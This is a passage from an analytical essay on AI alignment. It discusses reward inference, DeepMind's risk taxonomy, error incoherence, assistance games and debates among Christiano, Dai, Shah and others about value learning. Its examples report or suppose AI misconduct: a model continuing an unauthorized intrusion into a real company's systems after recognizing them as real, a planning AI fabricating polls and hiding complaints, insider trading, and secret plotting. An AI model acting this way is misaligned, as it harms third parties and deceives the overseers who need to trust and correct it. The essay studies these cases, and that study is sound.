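An AI that prefers the simplest explanation still can't rule out the perverse salad-lover, silly as that hypothesis seems, and much of the paper explains why. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, a standard way to make Occam's razor precise. The programs "take the dish with the higher value" and "take the dish with the lower value" are about equally long, and reversing the sign of every value takes very little code. In general, any explanation has a mirror image with the opposite reward function, about the same complexity, and an equally good fit to the behavior.

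Favoring simpler explanations can even favor the wrong one. The true explanation of the lunches might be that the person wants to eat healthily but gives in to cake when they see it. A full statement of this explanation would have to specify how strong the temptation is and what makes it stronger or weaker. If that took 20 more bits than the habit explanation, the universal distribution would initially give the true explanation about a millionth of the weight of the habit explanation. Observing more lunches would never change that ratio, because both explanations predict the same lunches.

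Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the true explanation of human behavior is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They support this with evidence about biases. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to account for the size of this effect and for why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds. How complex each explanation is also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation was the shortest, but they would need to know that explanation first.

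An AI that doesn't know the reward function can't rule out large losses by acting cautiously either. Suppose it knows only that one dish is worth 1 to the person and the other is worth −1. If it always serves cake, it might lose 2 points per lunch compared with the best choice. If it tosses a coin, it expects to lose 1 point, half the worst possible loss, whichever dish the person likes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem which implies that an AI that knows nothing about the reward function can't guarantee an expected loss below half the worst possible.

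### Evidence besides behavior

Asking someone whether they like cake can't settle the question by itself, because answering is also behavior, and the policy π already includes everything the person would say to every question. Someone who chooses perversely might also answer perversely. To learn anything from the answer, an AI has to assume that people usually say what they think. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption *normative*, because it expresses a view about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior, and observation alone can't supply it. They point out that people constantly judge each other's preferences and often agree, so people must share some normative assumptions. They hope that a few simple assumptions would allow an AI to infer the rest from data.

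The theorem is about policies, so it doesn't cover what happens inside the person. Two people could behave identically while one compares the dishes and the other reaches for the cake without thinking. A brain scan might tell them apart, but someone would still have to decide which brain activity counts as liking something, and that is not a technical question when a smoker craves cigarettes but wishes they didn't.

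The theorem applies to an AI's motives as much as to a person's. People who can't tell from watching the apple-buying assistant whether it wants to please H or just wants apples are in the same position as an AI watching someone pick cake. But unlike with other people, they can record everything that happens inside the assistant, alter parts of it, and run it again from the same starting point. They also know a good deal about its training. So Kosoy's question may have an answer for a particular system, but people can't find it from the system's behavior alone, and they would need to agree in advance on what a motive looks like inside the system.

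### What the system knows

A more recent attempt to draw the line avoids the word "trying". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), whose first author is the same Rohin Shah seven years after the original exchange, describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent AI from severely harming humanity. It groups risks into four areas. *Misuse* is a user deliberately getting an AI to do harm. *Misalignment* is an AI knowingly causing harm against the intent of its developer. A *mistake* is a short sequence of outputs that causes harm when the AI didn't know that it would. *Structural risks* come from the interaction of many people, organizations and AI systems where no single one is at fault. The areas can overlap, and they aren't meant to be exhaustive.

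Telling motivation and competence apart then depends on what it means for an AI to know something. Shah and colleagues use a very broad sense of knowing. They call an AI's behavior misaligned if it causes harm for *intrinsic reasons* that its designers wouldn't endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI could in principle predict, so it must be present in the AI or in its training. A factor counts if researchers could train a simple detector to find it in the AI's internal activity, even if the AI can't put it into words. An *extrinsic* reason lies in the outside world. For example, if an AI makes a joke about death to someone at a funeral, and nobody has told it about the funeral, the joke is a mistake rather than misalignment.

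DeepMind's plan draws the line in a different place from Christiano's definition, because it counts flawed training data and flawed beliefs as intrinsic reasons. One of its examples is an AI stock trader whose training rewards it for making money and penalizes it only when it is caught trading on inside information. The AI may come to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate, and the plan classes this as misalignment. On Christiano's definition, the AI could be aligned but mistaken, if it was sincerely trying to do what its operator wanted. An assistant that wrongly believes its operator likes apples, because its trainers happened to reward apples, would also move from competence to misalignment under the plan, at least if apples did any harm. So would Kosoy's Alpha, which wrongly believes that it lives in a simulation.

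In an example closer to Dai's concerns, an AI helping to plan a city gives every neighborhood the same layout. It knows most people wouldn't like this but believes they would agree "if they knew better", so it fabricates polls and hides complaints. Christiano had idealized "what H wants" in a similar way, so this AI could claim to be doing what H wants. He could answer that people also want AI systems not to deceive them. The knowledge test works without this reply, because the AI knows it is acting against its developer's intent.

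The plan leaves mistakes out of scope. Shah and colleagues argue that ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and that it should work about as well for AI. Developers can make AI systems more capable, keep them out of situations with extreme stakes, check their actions before they take effect, and deploy them in stages. The plan allows for two exceptions. An AI doing scientific research might develop a dangerous technology without realizing the danger, and military competition might push people into deploying AI despite the risks. Dai's oracle closely resembles the research case.

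This is Shah's old premise that well-meant mistakes are mostly small, and it is now easier to defend. In 2018, a catastrophic false belief counted as a mistake, so Kosoy could use one as a counterexample. Under the 2025 definitions, most catastrophic false beliefs count as misalignment, and the remaining mistakes come mainly from missing information. The drawback is that misalignment now includes a large share of what used to count as competence problems.

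Competence also affects the knowledge test directly, because a factor counts as intrinsic if the AI could in principle predict it, and more capable systems can predict more. If a weak assistant jokes at the funeral, it has made a mistake, but the same joke from a stronger assistant could count as misalignment because that assistant might have inferred the funeral from the user's tone.

Shah and colleagues say that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment, but they limit this to "specific inputs" and note that an AI's goals may depend on the context in which people deploy it. This concedes most of Dai's claim that alignment belongs to a system plus a situation. They also say that an AI would not be misaligned if its overseers knew everything it "knew" when it produced an output and always correctly endorsed what it did. Always endorsing correctly assumes that the overseers' own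 values are sound, so helping people understand their values might be necessary for checking alignment, even if it isn't part of alignment.

Protecting those values against other AIs mostly falls outside the plan's treatment of misalignment. Persuasion by someone misusing an AI counts as misuse. Structural risks include most harms from interactions among many people and AI systems, and the risk that values become locked in because everyone consults the same AI assistant about moral decisions. The plan sets structural risks aside, along with goal drift and novel risks from superintelligence.

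### Whether the system fails the same way each time

One can also sort an AI's failures by whether it fails in the same way every time, without asking what it wants or knows. Splitting error into bias and variance makes this distinction. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) defines *error-incoherence* as the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. A value of 0 means that all its errors are consistent, and 1 means that all are inconsistent.

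Suppose an assistant should always bring oranges, and it scores 1 for an orange and 0 for an apple. If it brings apples on all ten trips, its average score is 0. Its squared bias is (1 − 0)² = 1 and its variance is 0, so its error-incoherence is 0. If it brings apples on two of the ten trips, its average score is 0.8. Its squared bias is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The total error is 0.2, so its error-incoherence is 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8.

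Hägele and colleagues measured this on three models from OpenAI and Anthropic (o3-mini, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4) and on the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters. All of these models date from the first half of 2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, 500 programming problems, and questions about how a model would behave in situations relevant to safety, such as someone wanting to disconnect it. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and general knowledge questions, they used ten sets of worked examples and made three attempts with each set.

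The clearest finding was that the longer a model reasons or acts, the more of its error comes from variance. Longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question that used more reasoning than the median with those that used less. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were substantially more inconsistent. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget usually made its errors more consistent, but this effect was much weaker.

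The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest questions, though the trend for the hardest was noisy. Part of this may come from the measure. On a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, as with the 0.8 for the assistant above, so a model that passes more often automatically looks less coherent, and larger models did get more of the hard questions right. This effect can't explain the finding about reasoning length, since accuracy there either fell or stayed about the same.

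Christiano said that an incoherent system may not be trying to do any single thing. If errors on long tasks are mostly inconsistent, the same may be true of real models on the tasks that matter most. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In one of their examples, Sonnet 4 was repeatedly asked a two-option question about being disconnected, and its answer switched on almost every attempt. It is hard to say what a system like that is trying to do, although they chose the example because it was one of the most variable.

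Another of their experiments supports distinguishing motivation from competence. They trained small models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer descending toward the minimum of a simple mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. In this setting, one can measure something like motivation separately from something like competence.

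This is possible because the function's minimum is known. Bias is only defined relative to a correct answer, and Hägele and colleagues mostly picked tasks that had one. When they let models answer the safety questions freely, the researchers could measure how much the answers varied but not how far they were from being right. There is also no known correct answer for what a person would want on reflection. The researchers distinguish bias that arises when a model departs from its training objective from bias that arises when the objective departs from what people intended. They believe their tasks involved little of the second kind, and they worry that it would come to dominate as models improve. An AI that learns a mistaken picture of human values from its training would have this second kind of bias.

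### Three breaches disclosed in July 2026

A real case shows how the knowledge test works. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic had reviewed its evaluation transcripts after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), six of the 141,006 runs reviewed were involved, and four of those six affected the same organization. Willison dates the earliest incident to April. The models were doing security exercises that required them to break into a fictional target. Tarre (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that the models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access. This was false because the test environments were misconfigured.

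At first, the models' behavior looks like a mistake in DeepMind's sense, because they did what the exercise asked and the harm depended on their instructions being wrong about the outside world. The models then reacted differently to evidence that the targets were real. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that an internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was genuine, while Claude Opus 4.7 continued even after recognizing that the system was real. Under the knowledge test, the research model made a mistake and corrected it, while Opus 4.7 moved from a mistake into misalignment during a single run. Opus 4.7 had the same weights and task throughout, and only its knowledge of the target changed, much as Dai's imitation and oracle became unaligned only when a particular question came up.

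The misalignment may have started earlier if the model had the evidence for some time before acknowledging it, because DeepMind's definition counts anything that the AI could in principle have predicted. To find out, researchers would have to examine the model's internals as well as its transcript. Opus 4.7 may also have recognized the system as real and still believed that the exercise authorized the attack. That would be misalignment under DeepMind's plan, since a flawed belief of this kind is an intrinsic reason. Under Christiano's definition, it would depend on whether the model was sincerely trying to do what Anthropic wanted and had misjudged it. A transcript of what the model did next would fit either possibility.

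The six runs also don't show how consistent the behavior is. They amount to about one run in 23,500, but that figure includes runs in which a model never came near a real target. The relevant rate is how often Opus 4.7 would carry on after recognizing that a target is real. To estimate it, Anthropic would have to put the model in the same position many times, with a target that only appears to be real.

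## Learning what people want

When Opus 4.7 continued its attack on a system it had recognized as real, it may have been wrong about what Anthropic wanted, or it may have known and carried on anyway. Value learning can fail in both of these ways. It can also fail because nobody has settled what would count as success. So there are three tasks here, and intent alignment treats them differently:

1. Someone has to give the phrase "what H wants" a meaning that a machine can use. Christiano counts this as part of alignment.
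2. The AI has to care about what H wants, so that doing it is the AI's aim. This is the motivation part.
3. The AI has to find out the facts about H, for example that H prefers oranges and hates interruptions. This is mostly a matter of competence.

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano leaves most errors about H's preferences out of his definition because he thinks avoiding them is much less urgent than getting the motive right, and because he expects it to need totally different techniques. He makes an exception for the learning an AI needs in order to count as trying to do what H wants. He had previously used "the alignment problem" to mean the problem of building AI systems that share human values, which included efforts to clarify those values. That older usage covered one of the two problems that Dai found missing from the new definition.

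The tasks depend on each other. If "what H wants" means H's present wish, an AI can usually find it out by asking, but if it has Christiano's idealized sense, H's answer is only evidence of what H wants.

### Learning by interacting

In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI act in the same world, and both score points according to the person's reward function, which only the person knows. The AI starts with a set of reward functions the person might have and a probability for each. It updates the probabilities as it watches the person, and it chooses the action with the highest expected score. Because learning about the person helps the AI score, it doesn't have to be separately programmed to seek that information.

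Suppose the right fruit is worth 10 to H, the wrong fruit is worth 2, and asking subtracts 1 because it interrupts H. If the AI asks, it will bring the right fruit, for a total of 10 − 1 = 9. If it guesses apples, and the probability that H likes apples is p, the expected total is 10p + 2(1 − p).

| Confidence in apples | Expected value of guessing | Value of asking | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
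| 70% | 7 + 0.6 = 7.6 | 9 | Asks |
| 87.5% | 8.75 + 0.25 = 9 | 9 | Either |
| 95% | 9.5 + 0.1 = 9.6 | 9 | Guesses |

The threshold depends on the stakes. If H is severely allergic to one of the fruits, and choosing the wrong one is worth −1,000, guessing at 95% confidence has an expected value of 9.5 − 50 = −40.5. The AI would then ask unless its chance of being wrong was below 1 in 1,010. It doesn't need a separate rule about allergies, but it does need to know that H might have one.

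The AI can also learn without asking. Suppose it is 95% sure that H prefers apples, brings some, and H complains. It assumes that someone who prefers apples would complain 10% of the time and someone who prefers oranges would complain 90% of the time. Its new confidence in apples is (0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9), or about 68%, so next time it will ask. But an AI that treats every complaint as politeness assumes complaints are equally likely in both cases. Its confidence stays at 95% however often H complains, and it never asks. The two AIs have the same aim and see the same evidence, and differ only in their assumptions about how H's behavior relates to H's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behavior alone can't supply those assumptions.

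An AI that is 95% sure in cases like this, and right in only 60% of them, expects a reward of 9.6 per trip but averages 6 + 0.8 = 6.8. It would do better to ask every time. By Christiano's definition, it is still trying to help, because it is working toward H's reward. It fails because it has misjudged its own reliability.

Shah sees intent alignment as a generalization of this model because an AI that is trying to help someone would keep track of what that person might care about and look for evidence, even without a formal game. Assistance games assume, for example, that the person has a fixed reward function and knows what it is. Shah hoped that researchers could achieve intent alignment that produced the same good behavior without such assumptions.

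The generalization is harder than the game, though, because the game assumes two of the three tasks are already done. The reward function defines "what H wants", and the rules make the AI care about it by giving both players the same score, so the AI only has to find out what H wants. Engineers who train a real system can't simply stipulate what it cares about.

### A moral question the AI overlooks

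Unlike the AI in the fruit example, an AI may not know that there is a question to ask. Dai and Christiano discussed this problem in an exchange that led Christiano to write up his definition. Their example was *mindcrime*, the field's word for wrongs done to minds that exist only inside a computer. An AI might predict how people would react to a disaster by simulating them in so much detail that the simulated people suffer.

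If it never occurs to the AI that a simulation could suffer, it will put the value of asking about this at zero, so even a brief question won't seem worth the interruption. Christiano accepted that an AI could destroy value in this way, but he called it a moral error by an aligned system, of a kind that people could make too. He had no particular word for the problem of making AI competent enough to avoid such errors, and he classed it as part of "AI safety" instead of alignment.

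Dai first thought that such an AI is trying to do something he doesn't want, which is the de re reading. When Christiano explained that he meant the de dicto reading, Dai raised a different difficulty. He imagined a hand-written algorithm that infers what its user wants and optimizes for that, and that generally works well but fails to infer that the user objects to mindcrime. By Christiano's reasoning, this system also seems to be aligned. But errors about values vary in type and size, and Dai thought some must be so bad that nobody would still describe the AI as trying to do what the user wants, though he didn't know which ones.

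One can easily construct a series of increasingly serious errors of this kind. An AI could overlook the suffering of simulated people, or of animals, or of everyone except its user. It could conclude that its user cares only about apples, and turn farmland, towns and eventually the user's house into orchards. Each AI in the series might sincerely be trying to do what the user wants. Calling the last one aligned sounds absurd, but it isn't obvious where in the series the AIs stop being aligned.

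Christiano answered that, by contrast, an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone is not aligned, because it knows that people don't want this, which is why it keeps the plot secret. He granted that an AI could in principle kill everyone, even secretly, by mistake while trying to help, and thought any sensible definition would have to allow for that. In the cases between these two, everyone who talks about aligned AI has to tolerate some errors, because nobody is going to build an AI that knows every morally relevant fact. He thought there might be no sharp line between success and failure.

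This objection isn't decisive, since many useful words have vague boundaries. The vagueness is still awkward, because it is greatest for the largest errors, which also matter most for safety.

Dai proposed a more exact definition, under which an AI would be X% aligned if, with unlimited computing power, it would achieve X% of the greatest value physically possible. Christiano replied that unlimited computing power would make the AI's imperfect understanding of people irrelevant, even though that understanding is extremely important in practice and was what they had been discussing. He suggested calling an AI *asymptotically aligned* if it would make the best decisions by its operator's preferences given unlimited computing power and perfect information about the operator. He wanted to reserve "aligned" for how the AI behaves in the real world.

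Asymptotic alignment suggests separating not caring from not knowing by asking whether the AI would still do the harm if it had all the facts. An AI that simulated suffering people only because it had missed a fact about them, or about H, would stop, while one that was indifferent to what H wants would continue. Dai's hand-coded algorithm is harder to classify because it might misinterpret even perfect information. The test also can't be applied until someone defines "what H wants", since Christiano left "preferences" in his definition as a placeholder for a still undefined concept that would include the operator's more enlightened preferences.

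Christiano later described an AI that does notice the question about simulated minds. It is as uncertain about consciousness as it should be, but it is competing with rivals, so it takes a risk and runs simulations that people eventually regard as a catastrophe. He didn't count this as an alignment problem either, because people will have to deal with such questions whether or not they build AI. Asking H about consciousness might not help, since H doesn't understand it any better than the AI does. But the AI could ask whether H would accept the risk, and if it expected H to refuse and went ahead without asking, it would be hard to call it aligned.

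### Knowing what people want without caring about it

Dai also worried that an AI might be bad at understanding people. It would start from a "brain" very unlike a human one, so even with human-level general ability, it might understand its user less well than an ordinary human assistant would. Christiano wasn't convinced that it would be worse than a human assistant. Language models, which learn about people from enormous amounts of human writing, have since made the worry look less serious. How much that helps depends on whether an AI that knows what people want will also care about it.

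Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that it may not. He was responding to a tempting line of thought on which dangerous misunderstandings are impossible. If an AI is too stupid to understand the instruction to fulfill our values, it is too stupid to be a threat, and if it is clever enough to understand, we only have to give it the instruction. Bensinger's reply was that the genie knows, but doesn't care. His argument runs roughly as follows:

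1. Programmers have to give an AI its goals at the start, before it is intelligent enough to understand an instruction such as "do what we really mean".
2. So they have to use a substitute, some criterion that they can write into the program and that seems to track what they mean.
3. As the AI becomes more intelligent, it learns what they really meant. But it still uses the original criterion to judge its options, including the option of changing its goals.
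4. If the criterion was slightly wrong, the AI will understand the mistake perfectly well and have no reason to fix it.

People likewise don't give up contraceptives when they learn what evolution optimized them for.

Yudkowsky had illustrated the trouble with substitutes in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay about an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which brings about whatever future its user specifies. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be farther from the building's center, which leaves out almost everything the user cares about, including whether she is alive. Adding a regret button, which the device must prevent the user from pressing, doesn't help, because a flaming beam falls on the user before they can press it. In an assistance game, the AI would treat a press of the button as evidence that it had misunderstood the user, rather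 than only as an event to prevent, as the Outcome Pump does.

Bensinger's argument fits Christiano's division quite well. If an AI learns what people want as it becomes more intelligent, but doesn't automatically come to care about it, that is a reason to work on motivation first. Bensinger also assumes that programmers write the goal in advance as a formula. Modern developers instead train a large network, which has already learned in detail what people want by the time they start to shape its behavior as an assistant.

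### The dispute over GPT-4

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument*, argued that this difference should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He said they had never expected AI to be unable to understand human values. His claim was about *value identification*, the problem of obtaining an explicit function that says how good any outcome is, about as accurately as an ordinary person could judge. Understanding is not enough for this, because an AI that understood human values might lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people intended instead of following their words literally. Barnett thought developers would soon be able to ask one of its successors how good an outcome was and use its answers as the function.

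Barnett argued that MIRI had presented both specifying this function and getting an AI to care about it as difficult. In a 2017 talk, for example, Nate Soares of MIRI described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of how AI goes wrong, and the first fault he identified was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett reasoned that if GPT-4 shows that specification is easier than MIRI thought, the whole problem should be easier too. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

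Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said the complexity of human values mattered because it is hard to get anything into an AI's preferences, and harder if the thing is complicated. He considered getting it into the AI's predictions a separate and much easier problem. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, since smoother bearings would be useful if anyone could build the machine, but the lack of them isn't what prevents anyone from building it.

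Barnett thought this missed his point, which was that the function would simplify the remaining problem. Developers could write a short piece of code that queries a language model about what is good, and get the AI to care about the answer, instead of having to get it to care directly about something as complex as human values.

One critic said that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever picked up what is good. That code would be short too, and nobody thinks it solves much of the alignment problem. Barnett's defenders thought the comparison was unfair because a stranger is slower and less intelligent than the AI and can't absorb everything it knows about its situation, whereas a language model built into the AI could use the same knowledge. This is a good answer to doubts about the quality of the advice, but it doesn't explain how to get the AI to act on that advice.

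According to another reply, better knowledge of the world does make human values easier to specify, but it makes other goals easier to specify as well. Suppose training favors simpler goals in the way that the universal distribution favors shorter programs. In a weak model, "what people want" might take 100 bits to describe and some unwanted goal 90. In a stronger model with richer concepts, they might take 30 and 20. The description of human values is now 70 bits shorter, but the unwanted goal still takes 10 fewer bits, so training favors it as strongly as before. A shorter description of the right goal therefore isn't enough evidence that training will produce it. The example doesn't show that training will produce the wrong goal, because the numbers are invented and the gap could also shrink or reverse.

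Such a function would also be subject to Goodhart's law, so it could give good answers and still be unsafe to optimize. Suppose a language model rates plans correctly except for one in a thousand, which it rates as wonderful when it is terrible. Its rating of any single plan a person brings to it is very reliable. But if an optimizer searches through 10,000 plans for the one with the highest score, about ten of them will be terrible plans rated as wonderful, and the optimizer may well choose one of those. An average person's judgment would have the same weakness. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand much better than human-level moral judgment. That seems right for answering questions or following instructions, but less so for a function that a powerful optimizer will maximize.

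A commenter under the post noticed that part of the disagreement came from different meanings of "human values". Barnett meant what people say they value and how they say they would act, which anyone can find out by asking GPT-4 or a random person. MIRI meant something closer to what people would value after a long process of idealized reflection. Language models are good evidence that it is getting easier to find out people's present preferences, but much weaker evidence about Christiano's idealized sense of "wants", where people may not know the answer themselves.

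Barnett was right on the narrower point that there used to be two problems and one has become easier. Before language models, nobody knew how to write down an ordinary person's moral judgment in a form a computer could use. Now a developer can get a decent approximation by asking a model a question in English. Of the three tasks, this advances finding out what H wants and, for everyday purposes, giving that phrase a usable meaning, but it leaves open whether the AI will care about H's wants.

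Yudkowsky's reply also assumes that GPT-4 only predicts what people would approve of and doesn't prefer it. Another participant asked how anyone could know this. People can know that a network was trained to predict text without knowing what structure it ended up with, and that structure may deserve to be called a preference. On this view, when training makes a model less inclined to flatter its users, that is evidence that developers can influence its motives. A skeptic answered that current models may have no such structure, and that denying they have preferences is not a strong claim that needs special evidence. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a preference, but researchers can at least check whether models' behavior matches the values they express.

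### Whether models act on the values they state

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, built a dataset of about 14,800 actions, each linked to a value, across 12 cultures and 11 social topics. They used two tasks and three measures to compare language models' stated values with their actions. The mismatch was substantial and varied significantly between models and scenarios. They warn against relying only on a model's stated values to predict what it will do.

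*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tested whether reasoning before acting helps models keep to their stated values. In 4,941 scenarios across five domains, models had to state values, reason about a situation and write dialogue for it. Five measures tracked how well the dialogue kept to the values. Both proprietary and open-source models showed a consistent gap between their stated values and their dialogue, even when they reasoned explicitly. A model could produce a principled-sounding argument and then write dialogue that didn't follow from it.

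These results count against assuming that a model that talks sensibly about ethics will behave accordingly. They are less direct evidence about whether a model cares what its operator wants. Both benchmarks compare a model's behavior with the values it states, not with what it knows about a particular operator's wishes, and writing dialogue for a fictional situation is different from acting in a real one. The gap between stated values and behavior also may arise because the model lacks the values it states, has them but applies them badly, or has no stable values and answers differently each time.

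Repeating each scenario many times, as Hägele and colleagues did with their questions, would show whether a model departs from its stated values consistently or haphazardly. If a model's stated values include honesty but it writes flattering dialogue every time, researchers could explain to it exactly how the dialogue conflicts with honesty and see whether the flattery stops. The result would help distinguish a misunderstanding of honesty from a competing aim.

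*Pseudo-Deliberation* also tested a remedy, a group of AI agents that audit a model's output against its values. Having the auditors check and rewrite the finished dialogue improved the match between output and values more robustly than having them intervene while the model was reasoning. This suggests that AI systems can often recognize when text violates a stated value, even if that value didn't control how the text was written. Auditing improves the system's behavior but leaves the aims and habits of the model inside it unchanged. Whether that makes the system aligned depends, as with Dai's imitation and oracle, on whether the auditors count as part of it.

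## Helping people work out their own values

An AI can watch H closely and ask sensible questions, and H may still have no answer to give. For example, H may not know whether the suffering of a simulated person matters, or how to weigh people living in a thousand years against people living now. Better value learning doesn't help in these cases, because H has no settled view for the AI to find until someone has thought the question through.

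Shah thought this could wait until well-motivated AI exists, and Christiano partly agreed. Shah's case for waiting is spread over several comments, but it comes to this:

1. A well-motivated AI will realize that it should help people understand their values.
2. Until they do, it will avoid high-impact actions that nobody can reverse.
3. People who want to make progress on these questions will make it if they have enough time.
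4. So researchers can work on motivation now and leave value clarification for later.

Dai had doubts about all three premises.

### Seeing the need and meeting it

Dai agreed that a well-motivated AI would easily see that people need help with their values, but he thought helping them would be much harder. A doctor in 1700 could see that a patient with tuberculosis needed help, and could sincerely want to give it, but had no treatment that worked.

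*Metaphilosophy* is the study of what philosophical problems are and how people make progress on them. The doctor could tell whether the patient got better, but metaphilosophy has no agreed test for a good answer. If an AI talks H into a new view about simulated minds, it may have corrected a mistake or caused one, and H would have trouble telling which.

Shah accepted that metaphilosophy is hard and that people need to solve it eventually. He was quite unsure whether they would do so by default, and he thought it depended on the AI's operators. If the operators agree that there is a problem, a well-motivated AI stays deferential, learns more, and brings up arguments that they hadn't considered and that it believes are likely to be true. He was very pessimistic that the AI would help if the operators saw no problem, because an AI that learns its values from such people would probably learn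 that metaphilosophy doesn't need solving. The only solution he could imagine was to program in the right utility function by hand, which he considered hopeless.

So the first premise holds only for operators who already want the help. Christiano's idealized sense of "wants" might extend it to others, since someone who overlooks a serious problem would presumably want help with it after noticing it. But the AI would then have to pursue what its operators would want on reflection, even when they currently see nothing to reflect on. Whether training produces that aim, or only an aim to satisfy people's current views, is a question about motivation. If the motivation part has to settle this question, researchers can't postpone value clarification until that part is finished.

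It isn't clear which of Shah's two cases is more realistic. One commenter on *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* complained that safety-minded AI companies treat alignment as purely a machine-learning problem and seem to ignore its philosophical side. If this one person's impression is accurate, the people who will run the first very capable systems are closer to the bad case.

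Deference has another limit. Suppose people ask a deferential AI to make them permanently blissful, and it does. They would have cared about animal suffering if they had thought about it, but the bliss began before they got around to it. Someone discussing this example pointed out that even with a properly deferential AI, we still rely on people not to give it catastrophic orders.

### Waiting without doing damage

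The second premise requires an AI to recognize irreversible, high-impact actions before anyone knows what matters. Dai had objected that "irreversible" presupposes a standard of value. His example was a negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering and so wants to prevent space colonization.

Dai granted that the rule works when an AI is only slightly uncertain about values, because it can avoid any action that one of the few plausible value systems counts as irreversible. When the AI is very uncertain, the plausible value systems together rule out almost every action. Suppose it gives serious weight to both the negative utilitarian's view and the view that every year without space colonization wastes stars that nobody can get back. The AI then has no permitted action, because funding colonization is irreversible on the first view, and blocking it or doing nothing is irreversible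 on the second.

Turner designed a method called *attainable utility preservation* to avoid this problem. It penalizes an action that leaves the AI more or less able to achieve goals, even arbitrary ones, than it would have been after doing nothing.

Suppose a gardening AI can tidy a garden by trimming the hedge or by felling an old tree. Its designers pick three arbitrary goals and score how well it could achieve each, out of 10.

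| Arbitrary goal | After doing nothing | After trimming the hedge | After felling the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile up wood | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Keep the lawn in shade | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Clear a path to the gate | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Average change | | 0.33 | 2 |

If the AI gets 1 more point for tidiness by felling the tree than by trimming it, trimming is still the better choice, because felling adds an extra penalty of 1.67. Nobody had to tell the AI that the family loves the tree. But if the garden also has a bench with the name of H's late father carved into it, sanding the bench smooth changes none of the three scores, so the AI would get no penalty for it.

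Turner acknowledged that his measure would miss some complex losses of this kind. He considered them mostly negligible because they would come either from the status quo continuing or from something objectively mild, which seems to correlate well with what people find mild. This is plausible for benches but less so for mindcrime, where a computation could contain an enormous amount of suffering while barely affecting the outside world.

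Shah didn't insist on "irreversible" either. He said he meant something more like "continuation of the status quo". The AI shouldn't do things that would seem crazy to a person without asking first, much as most employees know when they need their manager's approval. It would only need to predict reasonably well what would alarm people, not understand impact perfectly.

Dai's response focused on the manager. He suggested thinking of a human as a really badly designed AI, full of security holes and confused about its own values, which had passed safety tests only on a very narrow range of inputs. A much more powerful AI can't safely ask such a system arbitrary questions. It would have to break each decision into smaller questions that the person can handle, then infer what they would say about the whole. If it did this badly, it might misjudge what the person would approve of, or the questions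 themselves might harm them.

Shah thought Dai was imagining a person who has to give the right answer about any action. Shah had in mind an AI that takes on new kinds of action gradually, with very risk-averse people who deliberate at length before approving anything that looks important. This makes the premise much more believable, but it also makes it depend on people being cautious and staying cautious while other people's less cautious AI systems pull ahead. Dai raised this competitive disadvantage, and Shah agreed it would make the problem harder.

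The status quo is not neutral either. Negative utilitarians would reject it as a default, and so would anyone who thinks the present treatment of animals is a catastrophe. The best argument for it is that it usually leaves later generations able to change course, which a bold action may not. That argument is weaker if AI is already transforming the economy, because it is then hard to say what continuing the status quo would involve.

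### Whether people would use the time

Shah and Christiano shared an intuition that people who no longer have to worry about food, shelter or disease could deliberate for a long time and make progress. Christiano thought people could relatively easily postpone working out how to deliberate, since nobody needs the answer until they start. He was less sure that helping people avoid errors when they deliberate could be postponed, and thought it might be more urgent.

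Christiano imagines AI systems competing, trading and dealing with the physical world on a person's behalf while the person waits and reflects, so that the person's values wouldn't have to adapt to those pressures. In the extreme version, the person sits in a box, or perhaps in cold storage, reflects and grows on their own schedule, and takes control of their resources when they reach maturity. He said Dai had given reasons why this wouldn't be wholly satisfactory even if it worked as intended, but he didn't think they were likely enough to change his priorities.

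Shah saw the remaining difficulty as social coordination, since people, and especially the operators of AI systems, would have to agree that metaphilosophy is hard and needs solving. He supported public writing about what humanity should do after it builds advanced AI, including the idea of a "Great Deliberation" before anyone uses the resources of the wider universe. He thought people would probably solve the problem if they had that agreement and a well-motivated AI, though he couldn't say how.

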